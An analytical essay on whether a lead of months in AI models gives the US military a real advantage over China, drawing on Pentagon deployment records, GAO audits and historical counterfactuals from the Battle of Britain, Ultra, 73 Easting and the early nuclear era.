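In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its chief digital and AI office to arrange 30-day deployment with suppliers, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A new board can waive any rule that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth also asked his staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend.

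A model can meet this target without anyone relying on it, because deployment comes before routine use. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth gave officials 30 days to define measures of speed and told them to report at least monthly. But under the strategy, those reports go to senior Pentagon officials, so outsiders have to work from launch dates.

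The best-documented launches are on GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It opened with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025 (Federal Times, *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use*, 2025). Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had reported that ChatGPT would arrive in "early July".

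Those nine months are how long the Pentagon took to admit two suppliers, not how long it took to adopt a particular model. But a model cannot reach users until its supplier is admitted. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so nobody could have used it through GenAI.mil until more than eight months later. That delay is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, and OpenAI had released better models by then.

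Claude never joined them, and the Pentagon cut back its use of Anthropic's models. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. The company then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, as Vincent reports, ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that these actions were illegal. The military's lead has to be measured from the best model it can use, so the dispute affects any estimate of that lead, because Anthropic makes several of the models that put America ahead, including Mythos and Fable.

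### What the auditors found

Most of the evidence for long lags comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, said that ordinary purchasing timetables suit AI badly. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not match how AI works. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a standard contract could take two years to award, by which time the product was no longer innovative. The contracts that GAO examined date from September 2018 to February 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so they show what he set out to change but not whether he succeeded.

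Weapons take far longer. In its latest annual assessment, GAO found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, up from the year before. Even the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes allows five years. A six-month lead in models is about 4 per cent of 12 years, and an ordinary schedule delay could erase it.

A GAO report of October 2026 examined the Pentagon's checks on its AI projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for these checks had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams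 had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers to rapid fielding. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck in "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". They need clean data, clear authority to act and links to old systems not designed for the purpose. If he is right, reducing testing could speed up deployment but delay routine use, because officers may avoid a system that hasn't been proven reliable.

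Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that a lead can disappear before the military has finished integrating the model that created it. New frontier models appear every four to six months, so a military that took 18 months to integrate each one would always be using a model at least three generations old. He proposes placing Pentagon staff inside the AI companies and paying the companies to give the military a period of exclusive use before public release. In the formula, each month of early access subtracts a month from the military's lag, which can become negative.

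An easier way to shorten the delay is to make models replaceable. The Department of War now tells its programme managers to build systems whose components they can swap at commercial speed. The first model would still have to wait until the surrounding system was built, but its successor might be in use within days. A lead of months would then matter much more to an army that had already built such a system.

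### How fast China's military adopts commercial models

The Cipher Brief makes the clearest claim that military adoption is slow, and for that reason calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless". It cites no study of how long adoption has taken. Later in the same article, it claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow". If that were true, years of delay would hold back the United States but not China, and China could easily be first to put its models to military use even if it released them later.

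The known cases of Chinese military use support neither extreme. DeepSeek's models are helping to modernise the Chinese military's health care, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that the article cites. The *South China Morning Post* reported in March 2025 that a military hospital in Wuhan had approved the use of DeepSeek's R1. The approval came less than two months after the model's release, which is fast, but it covers only one hospital. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built a prototype intelligence assistant on an early version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model from 2023. Their paper appeared about a year after the model, and a prototype is still some way from routine use.

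Chinese officers seem to have the same troubles as American ones. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read dozens of Chinese journal articles by defence experts. He found them worried about poor data, inadequate testing and networks that might not survive a war. The Chinese military does avoid one delay with open-weight models, because it can install them on its own computers without negotiating over terms of use. The dispute over Claude shows how long such negotiations can take. But nobody has published an average lag for either country, so the calculation above assumes equal averages for lack of data.

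### More copies of the same model

Armies also differ in how many copies of a model they can run. Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that America's main advantage is its total computing power, which matters more than the quality of its best model. A country needs only a fraction of its chips to train one excellent model and the rest to run copies of it. Heim compares the copies to employees, whom an economy can hire only if it has the chips to run them. His argument is strongest if the two countries' models are equal. He expected China to match American models that year, but it did not.

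His chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of computing power and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of just over six to one, though he writes of "roughly 10 times". Elbaum puts the shares at about three-quarters and 15 per cent, which is five to one. Suppose both countries have a model that solves a certain problem in 10 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. At six to one, the United States can make six attempts in the time China makes one, so its chance of solving the problem is 47 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for China.

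Running many copies of a model on the same problem helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Checking whether a program runs is easy, but an analyst who gets six different readings of an enemy's intentions is hardly better off than one who gets a single reading. Extra copies are also useless on problems the model can never solve. For these problems, a better model matters more than the number of chips.

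National totals of computing power may also be a poor guide to how much armies can use. If the United States gave its forces a hundredth of its computing power and China gave its forces a tenth, the Chinese forces would have more. Joshua Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google's public-sector business, writes in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that defence demand for AI computing far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of government supply. He wants the Pentagon to run more of its work in commercial data centres, and Google owns such centres. An enemy can cut the connection to a distant data centre, and The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access to the company's models only through the cloud.

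Heim's argument weakens the claim that every month of lead in AI models matters. If total computing power decides how much work AI does for an army, a government that gave up a month's lead but kept its chips would lose little.

### Software that users already have

The best argument against estimates of years is that a new model is software, and people who already have access can use it on the day their supplier switches it on. According to CNAS, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. Marcuse adds that GenAI.mil itself took only 54 days from order to launch. An analyst who already summarises reports with Gemini can use a better version as soon as it is available, without waiting for anyone to redesign equipment. The same should be true of programmers and of people who look for weaknesses in computer networks.

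Short lags would make release dates matter much more. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different amounts of variation, again with equal average lags.

| Standard deviation of each side's lag | Chance of fielding first with a two-month gap | Chance with a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 55% | 64% |
| 6 months | 59% | 76% |
| 2 months | 76% | 98% |
| 1 month | 92% | over 99% |

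If weapons belong near the top row of the table and desk work near the bottom, a two-month lead is almost worthless for a new missile but quite reliable for a new coding assistant.

Marcuse works for the company whose product he praises, but a same-day release is easy enough to check. How much it shows is less clear, because it concerned one model from a supplier that the Pentagon had already approved. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. In the summer, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was still "looking at" the higher classification levels the site would need for secret work, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. His department was also testing AI agents to fill in the paperwork for security approvals,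 which could shorten this part of the lag.

Access is also a poor measure of use. Marcuse counts 1.7 million "active" users, but MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon announced "unique" users, which could include people who logged in once and never came back. By Marcuse's figures, users had processed more than 11 million documents in about eight months, or between six and seven each on average, though they may also have asked many questions without uploading anything. Early users told reporters that the site was good for memos, slides and award recommendations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Help with that work saves time but has no effect that a rival would notice. Some of the users doubted that the site could do much more.

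The reply is therefore right about only a limited class of work, and even there the supplier matters. If the release gap is six months and China takes two months to field a model, as the Wuhan hospital did, Google's same-day release gives the United States a fielding lead of 6 + (2 − 0) = 8 months. With the nine-month wait for OpenAI's and Grok's models, the lead is 6 + (2 − 9) = −1 month, which means China fields its model a month earlier. One hospital and one website are thin evidence, but the two results differ by nine months, more than the release gap itself, because of contracts and security approvals.

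## Whether the technology changed the result: tests on past wars

The third premise is that the better model changes a result while the lead lasts. People have made the same claim about many earlier technologies, from rifles to codebreaking, and some historians have tried to test it. They can't rerun a war, so they rely on a *counterfactual*, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing had been different, in this case the timing of a technology.

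In a useful counterfactual, the historian first specifies the outcome to be explained, which may be the result of a war or only its cost or when it ended. The historian then changes only the date on which one side had the technology, or takes the technology away, and keeps everything that did not depend on it. Both sides must be free to respond, since an army that loses a technology looks for a substitute. The historian should also say how confident they are in the conclusion, preferably with a probability.

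For a lead of months, the comparison also has to be with the right alternative. An army without this year's AI model would not go back to pencil and paper, because it would still have last year's model. The effect of the lead is therefore

effect = P(result with the newer model) − P(result with the older model),

where P is a probability and both terms allow for the enemy's response. Most historical studies instead compare a technology with its absence, which will usually show a larger effect than a few months' lead would have had.

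### Three weeks in the Battle of Britain

In the summer of 1940, the German air force tried to win control of the sky over southern England so that an invasion could follow. It failed, and historians still disagree about how close it came. To help quantify this disagreement, *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) estimates what would have happened if the Germans had started earlier or chosen other targets. The study did not vary any technology, but it did test the effect of timing, using a start three weeks earlier.

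Bootstrapping works like drawing slips of paper from a hat, where each slip shows how many pilots Fighter Command, the British fighter force, lost on one day of the campaign. A computer draws a slip, records the number, puts the slip back and repeats this until it has enough days for a whole campaign. Some days appear several times and others never. The spread of results across 10,000 such campaigns shows how much the real result depended on luck.

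To test a different strategy, the authors make some slips more likely than others. The Germans actually spent 16 days mainly attacking airfields and 36 mainly attacking London and the area to its east. In one scenario, the campaign has 43 airfield days and no London days.

For each campaign, the authors then track the number of British pilots:

strength after *t* days = 1,259 + (0.85 × 11 × *t*) − pilots lost so far.

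Britain had 1,259 fighter pilots on 6 July and trained about 11 more a day. A new pilot counts as 0.85 of an experienced one because novices were less likely to survive their first month. The Germans win if British strength stays below a threshold for the ten days in which they would have had to order an invasion and not cancel it. Tides suited landing barges about once a fortnight until early October, so the Germans had only a few chances.

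Nobody knows how few pilots would have tempted Hitler to invade, so the study infers this threshold from a historian's opinion of the real battle. If the historian thinks Britain had an even chance, the threshold is 1,437.5 pilots. It is 1,383 if the historian gives Britain an 84 per cent chance, and 1,328.5 if the historian gives it 97.7 per cent. The highest and lowest thresholds differ by only 109 pilots, less than 8 per cent of the force. The study then keeps each threshold and changes the German campaign.

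| Campaign | Britain's chance if it was 50% in the real battle | If it was 84% | If it was 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to bombing London | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |
| Earlier start and no switch to London | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| Earlier start, more attacks on airfields, none on London | almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

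The percentages depend heavily on the historian's opinion, but all three historians have to revise their estimates substantially in the same direction. Fagan and colleagues consider this change more informative than any single percentage. It also helps show whether a factor was decisive. For the historian in the middle, Britain wins 84 of every 100 campaigns with the real dates and about four if the Germans start three weeks earlier, so at least 80 of those 84 victories depended on the Germans not starting earlier.

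The scenario changes more than the date, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a few weeks can decide a war. The raids on London still begin on 7 September, so nearly all the extra time goes to the heavy attacks that came before them, which last 51 days instead of 30. The Germans also get an additional chance to invade in late August. The scenario is closer to a test of 70 per cent more heavy fighting than of the same campaign fought earlier.

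In the simulation, the British don't respond to any of this. They actually had many fighters stationed elsewhere in the country and could have moved some south, but the simulation can only repeat days on which they had no need to. It also assumes that attacks on airfields would have kept producing the same results as on the sixteen airfield days if the Germans had continued them for 43 days.

The Germans also had no realistic chance to start earlier, as the authors say. France was still fighting for most of June, and the German air force had lost 1,428 aircraft there, about half its operational strength. When the authors gave 1940 more typical weather, Britain's chance rose from 50 to 58 per cent, but probably only because weather and German tactics had both changed over the summer. Nothing in the output revealed this mistake, so they present the test as a warning.

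A more basic limitation of bootstrapping is that it can't show what would have happened without radar. It only redraws days from the actual battle, and Britain had radar on all of them. According to *Clipping the Eagle's Wings* (Gray, 2012), most of the decisions that settled the battle came before it began, and by then Britain had already built its radar stations and the control rooms that used them.

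### Removing the thermal sights at 73 Easting

A simulation can remove a technology that was present throughout a battle. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) did this for a Gulf War engagement. On 26 February 1991, three troops of American cavalry, nominally on a scouting mission, ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while the Americans lost two, one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire.

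Biddle wanted to explain why the American-led coalition lost so few soldiers in a war it was expected to win. It lost fewer than one in 3,000 over the whole war, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the closest published forecast of its losses was three times too high. Most commentators attributed the low losses to American technology, and others to Iraqi incompetence.

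To separate the two, Biddle used Janus, a US Army simulation that follows each vehicle, and a detailed reconstruction of the battle from interviews, documents and surveys of the ground. He varied two American advantages. Thermal sights let US tank crews see more than 1,600 metres further through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could. And because the Americans controlled the air, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, which aircraft were likely to hit.

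He also varied two Iraqi mistakes. The Republican Guard had put its tanks behind heaps of sand on the surface instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. The Guard's outposts had failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
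| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | almost 50 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

How much the thermal sights matter depends on which mistakes the Iraqis make. Without the sights, the Americans lose 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes (16 instead of 2) and about 37 more when the Iraqis have been careless about their positions but have had a warning (39 instead of 2). If the effects of technology and skill simply added up, the two increases would be the same. When the Americans have all their technology, the Iraqis gain almost nothing by correcting either mistake alone, but if they correct both, the Americans lose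 almost 50 of their 68 vehicles.

This happens because either American advantage was enough to win the battle unless the Iraqis countered it. Thermal sights can't detect a tank that is below ground level, and control of the air helps less against crews who are back in their vehicles when the attack starts. American skill also mattered. When Biddle kept all the technology and both Iraqi mistakes but let the American formation straggle, the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles.

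Evidence from outside the simulation supports the same conclusion. American marines fought with tanks from the 1960s, mostly without thermal sights, and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its newest model. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with modern tanks nearly always lost to a practised opponent simulating an army with Soviet tanks.

The figure of almost 50 is less reliable than the rest. When the US Army ran its own simulation, it gave the Iraqis simpler positions, where a tank could not hide completely, and the Americans lost far fewer vehicles. Biddle's Iraqis are also unrealistically good at everything except the two mistakes he gave them, because Janus applies American standards by default. Without those mistakes, the simulated Americans are fighting something like an American unit in Iraqi tanks. Both sides also keep to their historical movements.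 One American officer, H. R. McMaster, told Biddle that he would have followed the same plan without his technical advantages, but other commanders might have waited for the sandstorm to pass.

Biddle describes no run in which the Americans lack their technology and the Iraqis make no mistakes, so the runs don't show how much the technology helps against a competent enemy. That is the question that matters most for the United States and China.

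The political scientist Daryl Press objected that either the coalition's technology or its skill was enough by itself for a one-sided victory. He cited a battle at the Burqan oil field, where marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that defenders often suffer few losses, whereas the coalition had spent most of the war attacking prepared positions. He also complained that Press had changed the question from why losses were uniquely low to why the victory was lopsided.

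The complaint is fair, but Press's question is closer to the one people ask about AI. If the coalition would have won without its thermal sights, as both men seem to accept, the sights did not decide the war. They saved lives because the Iraqis were careless. A lead in AI may likewise be worth much more against an enemy who has neglected his defences than against one who hasn't.

### How many years Ultra saved

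No simulation can cover a whole world war, so for questions on that scale historians depend on experts who know the records and can reason step by step, as Herbert York did for the hydrogen bomb. The best-known example concerns Ultra, the intelligence Britain obtained by reading the enemy's more important ciphers, especially those of the German Enigma machine. F. H. Hinsley worked on Ultra at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

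In his Cambridge talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four, but he did not think it decided who won. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra. Once the Soviet Union had withstood the German invasion and the United States had joined the war, he thought Germany would have lost eventually even without it.

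Hinsley (1992) had set out the steps more carefully in a London lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. He began with Egypt. In 1942 the British learned from decrypted messages when supply ships were sailing to Rommel's army in North Africa, and they sank so many that he ran short of fuel. Without Ultra, Hinsley argued, Rommel would have taken Egypt, and the British would have lost Malta too. The Allies would have finished clearing North Africa in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943, and would have had to postpone the Normandy landings.

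Without Ultra, the Allies might have abandoned the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, but then they would have faced the U-boats. From the middle of 1941, decrypts allowed convoys to steer around the U-boats. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month between March and June to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Ultra also helped to defeat the U-boats for good in 1943, together with better radar, more escorts and aircraft that covered the middle of the Atlantic. Hinsley thought the Allies could not have invaded in 1944 without it. He put the invasion in 1946, because by 1945 the Germans would have finished their coastal defences and had jet aircraft and new submarines.

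If the Allies had landed two years late and then taken as long to win as they really did, the war would have ended in the spring of 1947, which gives the lower estimate of two years. The higher estimate requires another two years of fighting in France and Germany. Hinsley said this fighting would have taken much longer than it did, but he gave no calculation of how much longer.

The British Academy's memoir *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports a more cautious estimate from him, that codebreaking shortened the war by up to two years and certainly by one. According to a letter reprinted in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, when he gave the Cambridge talk he did not know that a journal would publish it.

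The strongest objection came from a member of Hinsley's Cambridge audience, who asked whether the atomic bomb would have ended the war sooner. Hinsley answered that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, though he admitted that the Allies would quite probably have dropped it on Germany. His reason for leaving it out is hard to accept, because the American bomb project did not depend on Ultra. A historian who removes only Ultra has to keep the bomb, which was ready in the summer of 1945.

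If the bomb had ended the war with Germany as quickly as it ended the war with Japan, fighting in Europe would have stopped in August 1945 instead of May, and Ultra would have saved three months. That is the extreme case, because the Americans had few bombs and Hitler might not have surrendered after losing two cities. Even if the Americans had needed until the following spring, the saving would be about one year, not four. The saving would also be smaller if the Soviet army had defeated Germany while its allies waited to invade, a possibility Hinsley left open.

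He knew that counterfactual history was risky, and cited studies that imagine the United States without railways (Robert Fogel's is the most famous) as a warning. His account is more reliable where it stays close to what happened, and part of it comes close to directly testing whether a lead of a few months matters.

In February 1942 the U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. For much of this time the U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where they would have sunk many ships anyway. When they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, Allied losses rose steeply. Losses dropped for about two months once Bletchley could read the messages again. In March 1943 they were again among the worst of the war, although Bletchley was reading the messages. The Germans now had too many U-boats at sea for convoys to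 steer around, which reduced the value of the codebreaking even though the Germans had not copied it and did not know it existed.

Ultra also shows an adoption lag. In the spring of 1940 Bletchley read many German messages during the campaigns in Norway and France, but British forces had no secure way to pass them on and no people who knew how to use them. In May 1941 the British had the German plan for the attack on Crete in good time and still lost the island, although they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans.

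### The needle gun and the Chassepot

Sometimes we can compare two wars that differ in who had the better technology. Prussia's infantry had a better rifle than Austria's in 1866 and a worse one than France's in 1870, and Prussia won both wars.

The Prussian needle gun loaded from the rear, so a soldier could fire about five shots a minute and reload lying down. An Austrian with a muzzle-loader fired one or two and usually had to stand up to reload. Austrian commanders made this disadvantage worse by sending their men forward in dense columns to use the bayonet. At Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, nearly half of them captured, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

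France adopted its own breech-loader, the Chassepot, a few weeks later. It had about twice the range of the needle gun. At Gravelotte on 18 August 1870, the Prussians and their German allies lost about 20,000 men and the French about 12,000. But the French army withdrew into the fortress of Metz, where it surrendered in October.

| | 1866 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Better rifle | Prussia | France |
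| Better field artillery | Austria | Prussia |
| Faster movement of troops by rail | Prussia | Prussia |
| Winner | Prussia | Prussia |

The two wars refute the claim that the side with the better rifle wins. Better artillery doesn't guarantee victory either, since the Austrians had better guns in 1866 and lost. Prussia's organisation could explain both of its victories, and Michael Howard gives it great weight in his history *The Franco-Prussian War*. He describes the Germans moving about 460,000 men to the frontier in 18 days while the French mobilised in confusion. But two wars can't establish that organisation was the cause. Prussia faced a different enemy each time, with different generals and plans, and any of these differences could also explain the outcomes.

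Comparisons within the 1866 war help a little. On 24 June, Austria's southern army used similar bayonet charges at Custoza against Italians who also had muzzle-loaders, and won. Three days later, at Trautenau in Bohemia, an Austrian corps defeated a Prussian one but lost nearly 5,000 men, while the Prussians lost about 1,300. The needle gun inflicted heavy losses even on an opponent who won. Geoffrey Wawro's *The Austro-Prussian War* is especially critical of the Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek. If Wawro is right, better generalship might have saved Austria from a defeat on the scale of Königgrätz, even with muzzle-loaders.

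In 1870 the Prussians had no rifle to match the French Chassepot, but they found another way to counter it. At Gravelotte, the Prussian Guard attacked uphill across open fields towards the village of St Privat and lost about 8,000 men. The attackers took the village only after their artillery had shelled it and Saxon troops had outflanked it. From then on the Germans relied more on artillery, which outranged French rifles, and less on infantry charges.

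Neither rifle gave its owner a lead of only a few months over the enemy. Prussia adopted the needle gun in 1841, and Austrian officers saw it used when the two countries fought Denmark together in 1864. The Austrians had years to copy it or change their tactics. Their defeat shows what can happen when a rival does not respond, but they would have had less time to make that mistake if Prussia's lead had been short.

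### Tests that could work for AI

Governments have published very little about operations in which their forces used AI models, so outsiders can't yet run any of these tests properly. A defence ministry could run several of them itself.

Simulation is the most promising method, because old models are easy to run again. A ministry could hold the same cyber or planning exercise with the newest model and with one released six months earlier, against both prepared and unprepared opponents. The difference in results between the models would measure the advantage of a six-month lead, and comparing the two groups of opponents would show whether preparation cancels it.

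Such a test needs many runs. Suppose the older model succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the newer one 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the ministry would need about 390 runs with each model. If the newer model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the ministry would need about 40 runs with each. Detecting that preparation cuts the newer model's advantage by ten points would take roughly four times as many runs in total as comparing 50 and 60 per cent. A ministry can run automated exercises that many times, but not exercises with a staff of officers. If it holds one war game with each model, it will learn almost nothing about a lead of months unless the lead's effect is enormous.

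Bootstrapping would suit work that produces similar results day after day, such as defending a network or flying drones. Military records will include days with the older AI model as well as days with the newer one, so an analyst could simulate an earlier release by drawing more of the newer model's days, which isn't possible for radar. The result would be wrong if the enemy had changed its methods between the two periods, or would have changed them sooner in response to the earlier release.

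Paired comparisons are possible whenever some units get a model before others, or lose one. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its national security systems could roughly stand in for the months when Bletchley couldn't read the U-boats' messages. Analysts could compare the work of offices that lost the model with that of offices that never had it. But the two groups probably had different jobs to begin with, so choosing at random which units get the next model first would be a better test.

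For secret operations, the public will probably have to rely on experts like Hinsley, who took part in the work and later had access to the records. Insiders know the most, but they have reason to think their work mattered, and outsiders can't check their claims until the records are released. The British government began to release the Ultra records only in the 1970s. If governments keep the records of today's AI operations closed for as long, historians won't be able to start checking claims made in 2026 until the late 2050s.

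## Whether a rival can copy or answer in time

A rival *copies* a capability by acquiring the same one, and *answers* it by finding something else that cancels its effect. In March 1943, for example, the Germans had so many U-boats at sea that they cancelled the effect of Ultra. The advantage lasts only until the rival copies or answers it. The fourth premise is that the rival can do neither in time. Judging it requires separate estimates for copying and answering, but the published figures for the American lead in AI cover only copying.

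Three weapons of the last century help show what such estimates involve. People at the time claimed that being first with each one mattered enormously, and historians have since checked those claims.

### HMS Dreadnought

Britain laid down HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and had it in service by December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the four on earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy and had pushed the design through, told King Edward VII in 1907 that the ship had paralysed Germany, which had not begun a battleship for eighteen months.

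The paralysis ended in the summer of 1907, when Germany began four dreadnoughts of its own. The first of them, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after the British ship. German designers understood the idea well enough, but Germany needed time to draw up new plans, find the money and build the ships. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the larger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it didn't finish until the summer of 1914.

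Fisher's critics thought he had thrown away a bigger lead than he gained. Britain had about twice as many older battleships as Germany, and the Dreadnought made all of them less valuable. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, one of Fisher's predecessors, complained that the whole British fleet had been "morally scrapped". In August 1914, when war began, Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany about 13, so Britain's advantage had shrunk from two to one to about three to two. But Germany had been building hard since 1898 and would probably have narrowed the ratio anyway.

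In *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow*, the historian Arthur Marder defends Fisher by arguing that another navy was about to build a ship like the Dreadnought. The US Congress had authorised two in March 1905, seven months before Britain started building, and in May Japan laid down a battleship that its designers had meant to carry twelve large guns. If Marder is right, waiting would only have delayed the old British fleet's loss of value until another navy built such a ship. Jon Sumida, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy*, questions whether Fisher was thinking mainly of Germany. He stresses Fisher's wish to save money and his preference for battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

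Both sides of this dispute can accept that Britain had no war in which to use the 34 months. By 1914 Germany had copied the ship and also had weapons to counter it. In October 1914 a German mine sank HMS Audacious, a newer and larger dreadnought, and fear of mines and submarines kept the British battle fleet away from the German coast.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. The physicist Leo Szilard discussed the bomb in May 1945 with James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer. According to Szilard, Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe.

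Byrnes got little for it. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

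Winston Churchill argued the opposite in March 1949, saying that without the American bomb, Europe would already have been Communist and London under bombardment. His claim is hard to test because the invasion never happened, but David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, which draws on Soviet records and interviews, supports a weaker version. Holloway concludes that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to make concessions, because he didn't want to look intimidated.

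The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later, and the bombers it sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis were not equipped to carry them. Long before Stalin had his own bomb, he could answer an American attack with his army. American planners expected it to overrun most of western Europe before the bombing of Soviet cities could stop it.

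Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. Holloway judges that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. If so, espionage saved them two or three years and cut the American lead by at least a third. The effect might have been smaller, because the Soviet project was also short of uranium for its first reactor, which espionage could not provide. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so its scientists no longer depended on the American one.

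### Herbert York's hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and others argued that the Soviet Union might get one first, with disastrous results. President Truman sided with them in January 1950. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, a device the size of a small building with the power of about ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a much weaker, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and its first full equivalent of the American design in November 1955.

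Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Advisors* (1976) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In his alternative history, the United States builds the bomb only in response to the Soviet test of August 1953.

In the case York thought most likely, the Soviet Union builds a full hydrogen bomb years later than it actually did, because its scientists don't have the American Mike test to spur them on or to learn from, and the United States still builds one first. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States has its own at about the same time or somewhat later.

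A rough calculation supports the worst case. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to Mike, and only 20 from the idea that made the design work. Counting the same intervals from August 1953 puts an American test between April 1955 and May 1956, or between seven months before the Soviet bomb and about six months after it. York also pointed out that the United States had an answer in the meantime. Two weeks after Mike, it tested an ordinary fission bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By 1953 it had over 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had little more than 100.

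His two cases differ in how much the follower depended on the leader. If Soviet scientists needed the American example, then the United States holding back for three and a half years would have delayed them too, and it would have kept much of its lead. If they didn't need it, the same delay would have erased the actual three-year American lead.

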